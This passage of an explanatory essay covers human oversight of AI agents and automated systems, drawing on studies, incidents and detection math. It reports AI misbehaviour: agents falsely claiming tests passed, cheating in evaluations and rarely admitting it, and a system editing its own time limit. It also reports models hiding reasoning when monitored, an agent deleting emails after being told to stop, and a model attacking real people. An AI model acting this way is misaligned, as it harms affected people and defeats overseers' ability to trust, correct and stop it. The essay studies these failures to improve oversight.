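Suppose a developer checks each of five agents after every 12 minutes of work, and nothing alerts the developer in between. An agent makes a mistake at a random point in those 12 minutes, and the developer has one minute to stop it. The developer will look in time only if the mistake happens in the last minute, a chance of about 8 per cent, and must then recognise it and act in the time left. Supervising fewer agents wouldn't help unless the developer also checked each one more often. It might be better to let the agents do most of their work alone but make them wait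 for approval before the few actions that can do serious damage quickly. Fan-out could then be a reasonable estimate of how many agents the developer can keep busy, while the approvals protect against the fastest harms.

### When nobody notices for weeks

These calculations all assume that someone eventually looks at the right evidence. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic said it had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

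Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted, which includes both the time Anthropic took to find it and the time it took to report it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

There were two chances to intervene. The first was before the model submitted the form, when someone or something would probably have had to act within seconds. The second was after the submission, when there was still time to warn the police before a detective spent hours on the tip or contacted a victim's family. The delay probably did little damage to the investigation, but that was because the tip had been marked as spam at the recipient's end, not because of Anthropic's oversight. If a detective had believed the tip, a warning after 81 days could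 easily have come too late.

With a delay that long, it doesn't matter whether an overseer needs two seconds or two hours to decide. The only way to get a positive margin is to notice sooner. One option is to have software check each action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

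Such a classifier can cut detection time from weeks to moments, but only for the behaviour it is designed to catch. The model in the Philadelphia case needed web access for its task, so a check for unexpected internet access might not have flagged the tip. To catch the tip, a monitor would have had to recognise that filling in this particular form could mislead a murder investigation.

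## What does the overseer need to know, and who tells them?

However much time overseers have, they can't reliably stop a harmful action unless they can see what is wrong with it. With an AI agent, that usually takes five kinds of information:

- the goal, including any limits the user has set
- what the agent has done so far
- the state of whatever it is working on, such as the files in a folder or the prices on a website
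- what it will do next
- how sure it is, and which parts of its work are guesses

Overseers also need to know how agents tend to fail, as Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. In their view, a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They give the example of an automated research system from Sakana AI, whose users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the request and the final results could easily have missed this.

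### One task in four views

Suppose a parent asks an agent whether annual aquarium passes would save money for two adults and two children, aged five and two, who visit four times a year. If the passes would save money, the agent may buy them. The question comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), but the purchase and prices here are invented.

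The agent finds an adult day price of $40. It can't find a price for the five-year-old, so it guesses $30, and it correctly counts the two-year-old as free. Four visits would cost 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) = $440, and the passes cost $300, so the agent concludes that the family will save $140. But the family lives in the state, and a tick box on the ticket page would have shown resident prices of $28 for adults and $18 for the five-year-old. At those prices, four visits cost 4 × (28 + 28 + 18) = $296, which is $4 less than the passes.

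| What the parent sees | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | The agent will compare four day visits with the passes | The agent will fail to find one price and guess it |
| A single command, to pay $300 | The amount and what it buys | The comparison behind the purchase |
| The full log | The pages opened, the prices read and, somewhere among the other steps, the guess | The resident prices, which the agent never looked up |
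| The finished result, "you will save $140" | The answer | Which figures the agent found and which it guessed |

A parent who has to approve the payment is in the loop, but nothing in the payment request looks wrong. The parent knows where they live, so they could correct the most expensive mistake immediately if they knew the agent had assumed they live somewhere else.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

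Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows an agent's plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and its browser. They ran three tasks at once, including the aquarium question. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that question ended in a wrong answer.

In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived out of state, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

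Even a careful reader of the log could be misled, because the log itself could be wrong. One participant, who was ordering a pizza and side dishes, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

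| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Some of the gap may reflect easier tasks, since the tasks differed for each kind of summary, and people also spent longest on the specification. Their explanations are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the aquarium example, it is reasonable to look up the prices, multiply and compare, but the agent makes a mistake in one of those steps.

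The third study compared the original interface with a version that added a specification, highlighting and links. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using each interface for four.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
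| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because false stops (rejections of correct answers) fell from two to none. People were also more confident in the mistakes they still made with the new interface. With so few participants, the true effects could be considerably larger or smaller. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

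The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent's record showed that the agent had met it, even when the record was wrong. The researchers suspect these ticks made people overconfident. A better layout can make the agent's account easier to read without making it more accurate.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) varied whether people received any sign of a fault. Each of 36 participants completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made a built-in check fail, and in two it had a fault that the check missed. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

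People readily recognised the faults that made the check fail, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix a silent fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught everything. Skill in Python was a better guide, with beginners resolving 17 per cent of silent faults and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

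A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the next task, and only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a warning about one piece of work doesn't keep people alert for long.

### What an agent leaves out of its report

Developers often don't watch an agent work, and instead read its report of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

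Any useful summary leaves most things out, so the omissions alone don't make the reports misleading. But the reports gave almost no sign of which sessions had gone wrong. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

Some reports also described results that the log didn't support. One stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge code) when the agent had only inspected existing work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand 99 of the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, and found support in the log for 36. An AI model given the same job accepted 66, which suggests that a second model may accept too many claims when used as a checker.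 Because these were the harder cases, they don't show how often agents' claims are false in general.

The reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely the further the agent had departed from it. Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers measured it. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The missing test runs are therefore stronger evidence than this pattern that agents' reports understate changes of plan.

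An agent's report is weak evidence about its errors mainly because the agent usually writes it with the same mistaken beliefs that caused them. If it has misread a price, it will probably report the misread price. How much a report should reassure a reader depends on how often the agent would write the same thing if the work were faulty:

odds of a fault after the report = odds before × P(report if faulty) ÷ P(report if sound)

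Suppose one code change in ten is faulty, and the agent writes "all tests pass" for 95 per cent of its sound changes and 80 per cent of its faulty ones. That statement lowers the chance of a fault only from 10 to 8.6 per cent. If the developer instead runs a test that 95 per cent of sound changes pass, but only 20 per cent of faulty ones, a pass lowers the chance from 10 to 2.3 per cent.

### Could the overseer have reached the same judgment alone?

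Baum and Laux propose testing how far a person's judgment depends on a machine by asking whether the person could, at least in principle, have formed the same judgment by independent means. A radiologist who looks at a mammogram as well as the marks an AI system has put on it could have done so, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an AI-generated overlay could not, because the system supplies part of what the surgeon perceives.

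An overseer's position in the loop doesn't determine how much they depend on the system. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care doctor who oversees a system that warns of deteriorating patients. The doctor is on the loop and can override any alert. But after long use, the doctor may have learned to recognise danger the way the system does, and so may miss the same patients. Baum and Laux consider this a weak basis for oversight because oversight requires judgment at least partly independent of the system.

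The test is useful, but a person can pass it without checking anything independently. A developer who could read the code but reads only the agent's summary passes, because they could have formed their own view. For a particular approval, it matters more which evidence the person used and where it came from.

Getting independent evidence can take considerable effort. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, points out that a link to the agent's source may open the page without the filters the agent applied, so the user has to recreate the search. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants complained that with an agent's citations, "We can only validate by the path they go through". Someone who follows the aquarium agent's links will confirm that the adult price is $40, but won't find the resident prices unless they look elsewhere on the page.

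Independence matters for oversight because a person who relies on the system's interpretation of a case is likely to share its mistakes. Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, and the surgeon may well operate better with the overlay than without it.

### What the 737 MAX pilots didn't know

The first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened off Indonesia in October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. The pilots had switches that could stop the flight control system, MCAS, from pushing the nose down, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual and training. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report that the omission made it harder for the crew to respond.

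MCAS relied on a single sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated. The aircraft had a second sensor, and an alert should have warned the crew that their readings differed, but it never appeared because Boeing hadn't enabled it correctly.

Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, used the switches and reached their destination. But the captain's written report mentioned neither the continuous stall warning nor the switches, so the mechanics and the next crew lacked that information. People's reports can also leave out what the next overseer most needs to know.

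Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the nose-down movement and follow an existing procedure, whatever its cause. The earlier crew's success gives that assumption some support. But the NTSB found in a 2019 safety report that Boeing's simulator tests hadn't included the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots had independent evidence that the nose was dropping, but they lacked the knowledge to interpret it quickly while several alarms competed for their attention.

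Knowing about MCAS might not have been enough. Boeing had told airlines about the system before the second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the pilots used the switches but then couldn't adjust the aircraft's trim by hand.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer who reads it can learn things that the final message leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than an earlier model to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its own reasoning. AISI needed access to the reasoning to make that comparison.

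This source is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

One reason is that models often recognise tests. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Models can also solve harder problems than before without writing down any steps.

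A model that considers whether it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, but AISI can't rule out that it does. Honest-looking reasoning in a test is therefore limited evidence of what the model will write or do in ordinary use.

Stated reasoning can also be wrong without any sign that the model is hiding something. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An overseer who read only the reasoning might have accepted the explanation and let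 the attack go ahead.

An overseer may not learn much by asking a model afterwards what it did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The models rarely admitted to cheating or mentioned it in their reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

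If an agent's reasoning reveals a harmful plan, the overseer still has good reason to stop it, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker grounds for approving an action. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning.

### Does more information always help?

A complete record is valuable after an accident because summaries can leave things out, reasoning can mislead, and no overseer can find a fault in steps that nobody recorded. But at 30 seconds an action, the typical session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data would take half an hour to review.

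In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, participants found the original record long and repetitive, and several still found the improved version overwhelming. The supporting evidence in the interface reassured some participants, who accepted wrong answers without looking at all of it. Others carefully checked the arithmetic, which was easy to verify, but missed an error elsewhere.

How the information is organised matters too. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, using either a standard dashboard or a new interface with the same categories of information. They answered 93 per cent correctly with the new interface and 80 per cent with the dashboard. The test was small and measured whether people could find facts in a record, so it doesn't show whether they would notice a mistake that nobody had asked them about.

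Overseers probably benefit most from information that could change their decision. In the aquarium example, a note beside the payment button could state that the agent had guessed the child's price and assumed the family lived out of state. The parent could read the note in a few seconds and correct the assumption about residency from memory. The agent might leave its guess out of the note, but ordinary software could compare the prices in the agent's calculation with those on the pages the agent opened. The child's $30 price would not appear on any of those pages, so the software could flag it without relying on the agent's account.

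## What can the overseer stop or undo?

An overseer who recognises a harmful action in time still has to be able to do something about it. Policies often call this the "authority to override", a phrase that covers three different things:

- Technical power means that the system obeys. A developer has it if the agent stops when they press stop.
- Formal permission means that the organisation's rules let the overseer use that power. A junior developer may have a working stop button and orders not to touch it during a product launch.
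- Freedom from penalty means that the overseer won't suffer for using it. A developer lacks this if their manager counts every interruption against them.

An overseer can lack any of these while their job title and their place in the process stay the same.

### Three overseers without authority

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, lacked technical power over the agent mentioned earlier, which kept deleting her emails while she told it from her phone to stop. She had instructed the agent, OpenClaw, to confirm before acting, which should have put her in the loop. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she had first tried it on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost her instruction during "context compaction", in which an agent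 condenses the record of a long task to make room for more. Her approval requirement existed only in the agent's memory. If separate software had blocked every deletion she hadn't approved, she would have stayed in the loop even after the agent lost the instruction.

In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor points out that Ofqual had set up an external advisory group but given it no formal power to change how the algorithm was applied. Even if the group had found a serious fault, it would have had to leave the correction to Ofqual.

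Employees of the US company NaviHealth, part of the insurer UnitedHealth, seem not to have been free to depart from its algorithm's projections without risking a penalty. The algorithm projected how many days a patient would need in a nursing home. The companies told the health news outlet STAT that the projection was only a guide, so employees were formally free to depart from it. But *Denied by AI*, the STAT reporters' summary of their investigation, says that employees who didn't follow it almost exactly risked dismissal. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, NaviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3 per cent of the projected days, and narrowed the target to 1 per cent in 2023.

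A 1 per cent target leaves very little room for judgment. If the algorithm projected 1,000 days in total for a case manager's patients, the case manager could add only 10. One patient who needed two more weeks would exceed that limit.

UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use the algorithm to decide coverage and that a lawsuit over the algorithm has no merit. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) in that lawsuit alleges that employees who deviated from the algorithm's output were disciplined and dismissed.

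### Stopping halfway

An overseer may have the technical power to stop a task, pause it so that it can continue later, correct what the system will do next, or restore things to how they were. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI assuring users of ChatGPT's agent mode that "you're always in control", because they can interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop a task. These controls affect the agent's next steps but don't repair what it has already done.

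Stopping an agent partway through a task can even create a problem. Suppose an agent has to replace the password of a database that twelve programs use. It changes the password in the database, then gives the new one to each program in turn. If the developer stops the agent after the fifth program, the other seven can't connect, though all twelve worked before it started and would have worked if it had finished. The developer then has to restore the old password or finish the job by hand, and either way must find out which programs the agent had reached.

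Designers can sometimes prevent this by grouping steps into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. They could also let the database accept both passwords until the last program has switched. Neither method helps once a step has had an effect outside the system, such as an email sent to a customer.

### Making a bad approval recoverable

Reversibility matters most when the approver has already made a mistake. Suppose an agent prepares an £8,000 payment to a supplier but takes the account number from a fraudulent email. A clerk glances at the familiar name and approves the payment. If the money goes out immediately, the company may never recover it. If the company holds payments to new accounts for a day and notifies the supplier at an address it already has on file, the supplier can reply that the account isn't theirs, and the company can cancel the payment.

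Let *c* be the chance that the approver stops a harmful action, and *r* the chance that someone discovers and fully reverses one that the approver let through. The share of harm that remains is:

remaining harm = (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*)

If the clerk stops 14 per cent of such payments and suppliers report half of the rest in time, 43 per cent still go wrong (0.86 × 0.5), compared with 86 per cent without the delay. The delay halves the company's losses without making the clerk more attentive. The supplier's reply is useful because the supplier knows something the clerk doesn't. If the clerk reread the same invoice the next morning instead, *r* might be close to zero.

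An agent that can write emails but not send them gives its user time to find a mistake, and one that can only move emails to a holding folder can't permanently delete an inbox. A backup protects a company only if the agent can't reach it. The agent that destroyed a production database in nine seconds destroyed the backups too. Restoring a backup also discards whatever people have done since it was made. Some harms can't be undone at all, such as a leak of medical records that people have already read.

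### Clerks who seldom overruled the computer

Poland's job centres provide one of the clearest records of how often people override software when they are formally allowed to. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" using 24 questions on topics such as education and willingness to move. The software answered eight from existing records, and a clerk filled in the rest during an interview. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and nobody could appeal it. About a third of people fell into the third profile, for whom most job centres had almost nothing to offer.

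Clerks could change the profile the computer produced. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that clerks did this in only 0.58 per cent of cases, although 49.3 per cent of them had done it at least once. Even the clerks who had changed a profile can't have done so often.

An override rate this low could mean that the computer was nearly always right, or that clerks rarely acted on their doubts. The rate is a product:

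override rate = P(clerk disagrees) × P(clerk overrides, given that they disagree)

The rate of changed results would be 0.58 per cent whether clerks disagreed with 0.58 per cent of results and changed them all, or disagreed with 20 per cent and changed about one in 34 of those. The ministry's statistics would look the same in both cases, even though the outcomes would be very different for the unemployed people concerned.

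The clerks' authority appears to have been weak. They had to type a justification to change a profile but not to leave it as it was. The software displayed a highlighted warning that it registered all changes, and the ministry could see every one. In a later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that clerks were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it.

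The quality of the advice is also doubtful. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* (2021) that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. It used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and its designers fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. This makes it unlikely that more than 99 per cent of the profiles were right, though it doesn't show that clerks would have known which ones to change.

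Clerks also had influence that the override rate doesn't measure. The list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work had 22 options, but homelessness wasn't among them. One clerk ticked "too much competition" if a person's main problem was having no address. Choices like this could change the score before the computer produced a profile, so a low override rate doesn't even establish that clerks deferred to the computer.

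### Telling good advice from weak authority

The ministry could have learned more by asking a sample of clerks to choose a profile before they saw the computer's. The gap between how often their choices differed from the computer's and how often they changed its result would have measured their reluctance to override it. The ministry could also have dropped the written justification requirement in some randomly chosen offices. A sharp rise in overrides there would have shown that the requirement discouraged clerks from overriding the computer.

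The ministry would also have needed to know whether the clerk or the computer was right when they disagreed. Independent experts could have judged each person's needs in a sample of disputed cases, without knowing which profile came from the clerk and which from the computer. If the experts usually agreed with the computer's profile, the low override rate would have been a good sign, whatever its cause.

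At NaviHealth, agreement between staff and the algorithm would be almost no evidence that the algorithm was accurate, because managers had set a target for agreement. Appeals provide some outside evidence. The lawsuit claims that patients or their families who appealed denials based on the algorithm won more than 90 per cent of the time. But few people appeal, and those who do probably have unusually strong cases. If 100 of 10,000 patients denied coverage appealed and 90 won, at least 90 denials would have been wrong, but nobody would know how many of the other 9,900 were.

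### Why agreeing can be the safer choice

The EDPS notes that operators may decline to override because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. Suppose, for example, that a clerk gets nine times as much trouble for wrongly changing a result as for wrongly leaving it, because the change is in the clerk's name and the original error was the computer's. If *p* is the chance that the computer is wrong, the expected trouble is 9 × (1 − *p*) for changing the result and *p* for leaving it. A clerk who wants to stay out of trouble will change the result only if *p* is more than 0.9, and so will leave it even when 80 per cent sure that the computer is wrong.

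A heavy workload also makes disagreeing harder. In 2014 each Polish clerk was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average. That December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to fill in. A clerk who stopped to write a justification would have had even less time for the next person. *How context matters* (2025), another study of the Polish scheme, argues that researchers have concentrated on the mental limitations of overseers and neglected influences such as workload, which it groups under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

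Discretion over how to check may also matter. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that used their expertise, such as making sure borderline answers received fair grades or looking for points the AI tended to award wrongly.

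Participants also wanted a clear account of their responsibilities and a sense that they were contributing something. Faas and colleagues link these wishes to research on work design, which studies how the content and organisation of a job affect the people who do it. The workshops didn't measure how many errors people caught, so they can't show that a more satisfying job produces better oversight. But an employer who dictates every step of a check and allows 15 seconds for it prevents overseers from using much of the judgment they were supposedly hired for.

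### Who takes the blame?

People can have little authority over a system and still take the blame when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. News reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. The design of the controls also made it hard for either pilot to tell what the other was doing, and at one point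 they made opposite inputs, one pushing forward while the other pulled back.

In normal operation, the flight computer on such an aircraft overrides any command that would cause a stall. Elish contrasts this division of control with US regulations, which still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" over it, even though computers have taken over much of the control.

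She sees the same pattern in the Tempe crash. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. The NTSB later blamed both Uber's safety practices and the operator's inattention, so the operator deserved at least some of the blame, even if the operator was badly placed to prevent the crash.

The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. The display indicated that the dose hadn't been delivered, so technicians gave it again. The public blamed the machine. Elish suggests this was because the technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and because the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiries had assigned responsibility to the manufacturer. Crumple zones are more likely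 to form when a dramatic accident makes the news before anyone has investigated it.

An article on AIhub extends the idea to the periods between accidents, arguing that people near an automated system quietly correct many of its mistakes and the system then gets credit for being reliable. The Polish clerks who found a place for homelessness among the 22 options may be an example, because their adjustments would have made the questionnaire seem to fit people better than it did.

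### The case for a named person

None of this proves that organisations should stop naming a responsible person. DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, defends the practice in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026). The paper distinguishes traceability, which means being able to reconstruct from logs how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a human who must answer for the consequences, so better logs can't replace that person. It also rejects the argument that opaque algorithms make responsibility uniquely hard to assign, because human decisions under the stress of war have always been opaque.

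Giving a named person a veto can improve decisions as well as identify whom to punish for bad ones. Someone who knows beforehand that they will have to explain a decision has a reason to examine it and to veto it if they can't defend it. Consistent with this, the students in Skitka's experiment who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility tended to make more errors. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's or manager's.

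The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a company can name more than one person. A case manager can answer for a decision about a patient, and the executive who set the 1 per cent target can answer for the target. Naming only the case manager would shift blame for the target from the executive to the case manager. Passi and Singh similarly recommend that organisations assign oversight only together with the time, training, authority and expertise it requires.

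### When overriding makes things worse

An overseer with the authority to intervene can also do damage. In 1979 a relief valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators, who had no direct reading of the water level and faced many alarms, concluded there was too much water and shut the pumps off. More than a third of the core melted. A journalist who covered the accident later said "the plant would have saved itself" if the operators hadn't intervened.

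The operators had the technical power to override the safety system, and using it made the accident much worse. On Flight 447, the flight computer would normally have prevented the stall, but the loss of the speed readings switched off that protection and gave the pilots more authority than usual. In both cases, people misunderstood what was happening, and an automatic system that didn't respond to their inputs would have done better at that moment. Automation can also do worse than people, as it did when the 737 MAX's flight control system kept pushing the nose down.

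Smaller harmful interventions are harder to see. Polish clerks described a strategy of making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the computer's score. The clerk may have thought this realistic, but it cut the person off from most of the help on offer. More freedom to change profiles could have led to more decisions like this, as well as more corrections of the computer's mistakes.

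Whether the power to override reduces total errors depends on how accurate the system already is. Suppose a system gets 95 of 100 decisions right, and the overseer fixes 3 of the 5 errors but wrongly changes 5 per cent of the correct decisions. The overseer removes 3 errors and adds 4.75, so the total rises from 5 to 6.75. Overriding would reduce the total only if the overseer wrongly changed less than about 3 per cent of the correct decisions. If the system got 99 of 100 right and the overseer still fixed 60 per cent of the errors, that limit would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

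These figures weight all errors equally, but an overseer who prevents one disaster may be worth having even if they add several small errors. The harm from a mistaken intervention also depends on what the overseer does. Pausing a sound payment for an hour usually does little harm, while sending it to a different account can lose the full amount. But stopping something isn't always the cautious choice, since that was the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island.

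## Which errors can an overseer detect at all?

Intervening does more good than harm only if the overseer can tell faulty actions from sound ones. Some faults are easy to spot, while others look just like good work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, therefore lists the detectability of errors among the factors that determine whether overseers catch them, along with the overseer's ability and the interventions available.

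### Seeing a fault and objecting to it

A reviewer who lets a fault through may have been unable to see it, or may have had doubts and decided not to object. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates these two possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

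Suppose every action arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. These levels form a bell curve around a low average for sound actions, and one of the same width around a higher average for faulty actions. The curves overlap because some sound actions look odd and some faulty ones look normal. The reviewer objects whenever their suspicion passes a certain threshold.

The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"). It describes how well the reviewer can tell faulty from sound actions, and at 0 they can't do so at all. The criterion, *c*, describes where the reviewer puts the threshold, and so how readily they object. Both can be calculated from the catch rate and the rate of false stops:

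d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-stop rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. A criterion of 0 is neutral, with the threshold halfway between the two averages. A positive criterion means the reviewer is more reluctant to object.

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion. The threshold is then one standard deviation above the average for sound actions and one below the average for faulty ones, so the reviewer catches 84 per cent of faults and wrongly stops 16 per cent of sound actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is faulty, then in a million actions the reviewer catches about 841 of the 1,000 faults but also stops about 158,500 sound actions. Only about 1 objection in 190 is right.

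Few workplaces would put up with that many interruptions. If the reviewer raises the threshold until false stops fall to 1 per cent, the catch rate falls to about 37 per cent, even though the reviewer's ability and effort are unchanged.

| Reviewer | Faults caught | Sound actions stopped | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ of 2, neutral threshold | 84% | 16% | 1 in 190 |
| d′ of 2, higher threshold | 37% | 1% | 1 in 28 |
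| d′ of 3, false stops still at 1% | 75% | 1% | 1 in 14 |

Telling the reviewer to be more suspicious only moves the threshold, so the reviewer misses fewer faults but makes more false stops. To catch more faults without more false stops, the reviewer needs a higher d′, for instance through better evidence or more knowledge of the task.

The best threshold depends on how rare faults are and how much each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard rule. If only mistakes carry a cost, it simplifies to:

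β = (P(sound) ÷ P(faulty)) × (cost of a false stop ÷ cost of a missed fault)

The reviewer should object only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty action as from a sound one. When 1 action in 1,000 is faulty, the neutral threshold is best only if a missed fault is about 1,000 times as bad as a false stop. The higher threshold in the table is best if a missed fault is about 70 times as bad. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 would catch fewer than 1 per cent of faults.

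A low catch rate can therefore be sensible when faults are rare and interruptions do a lot of harm. But the reviewer may weigh these harms differently from the company, because a false stop annoys a colleague today, while a missed fault may come to light months later in another department.

Overall accuracy hides these differences. In the example, the neutral reviewer makes the right decision 84 per cent of the time, the stricter one 99 per cent, and someone who approves everything 99.9 per cent. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticises studies of AI-assisted decisions because measuring accuracy doesn't show whether an aid has shifted people's threshold. A catch rate alone is also ambiguous, because without a rate of false stops, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's testers failed to see the dangerous commands or had become reluctant to object.

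### What rarity does to a searcher

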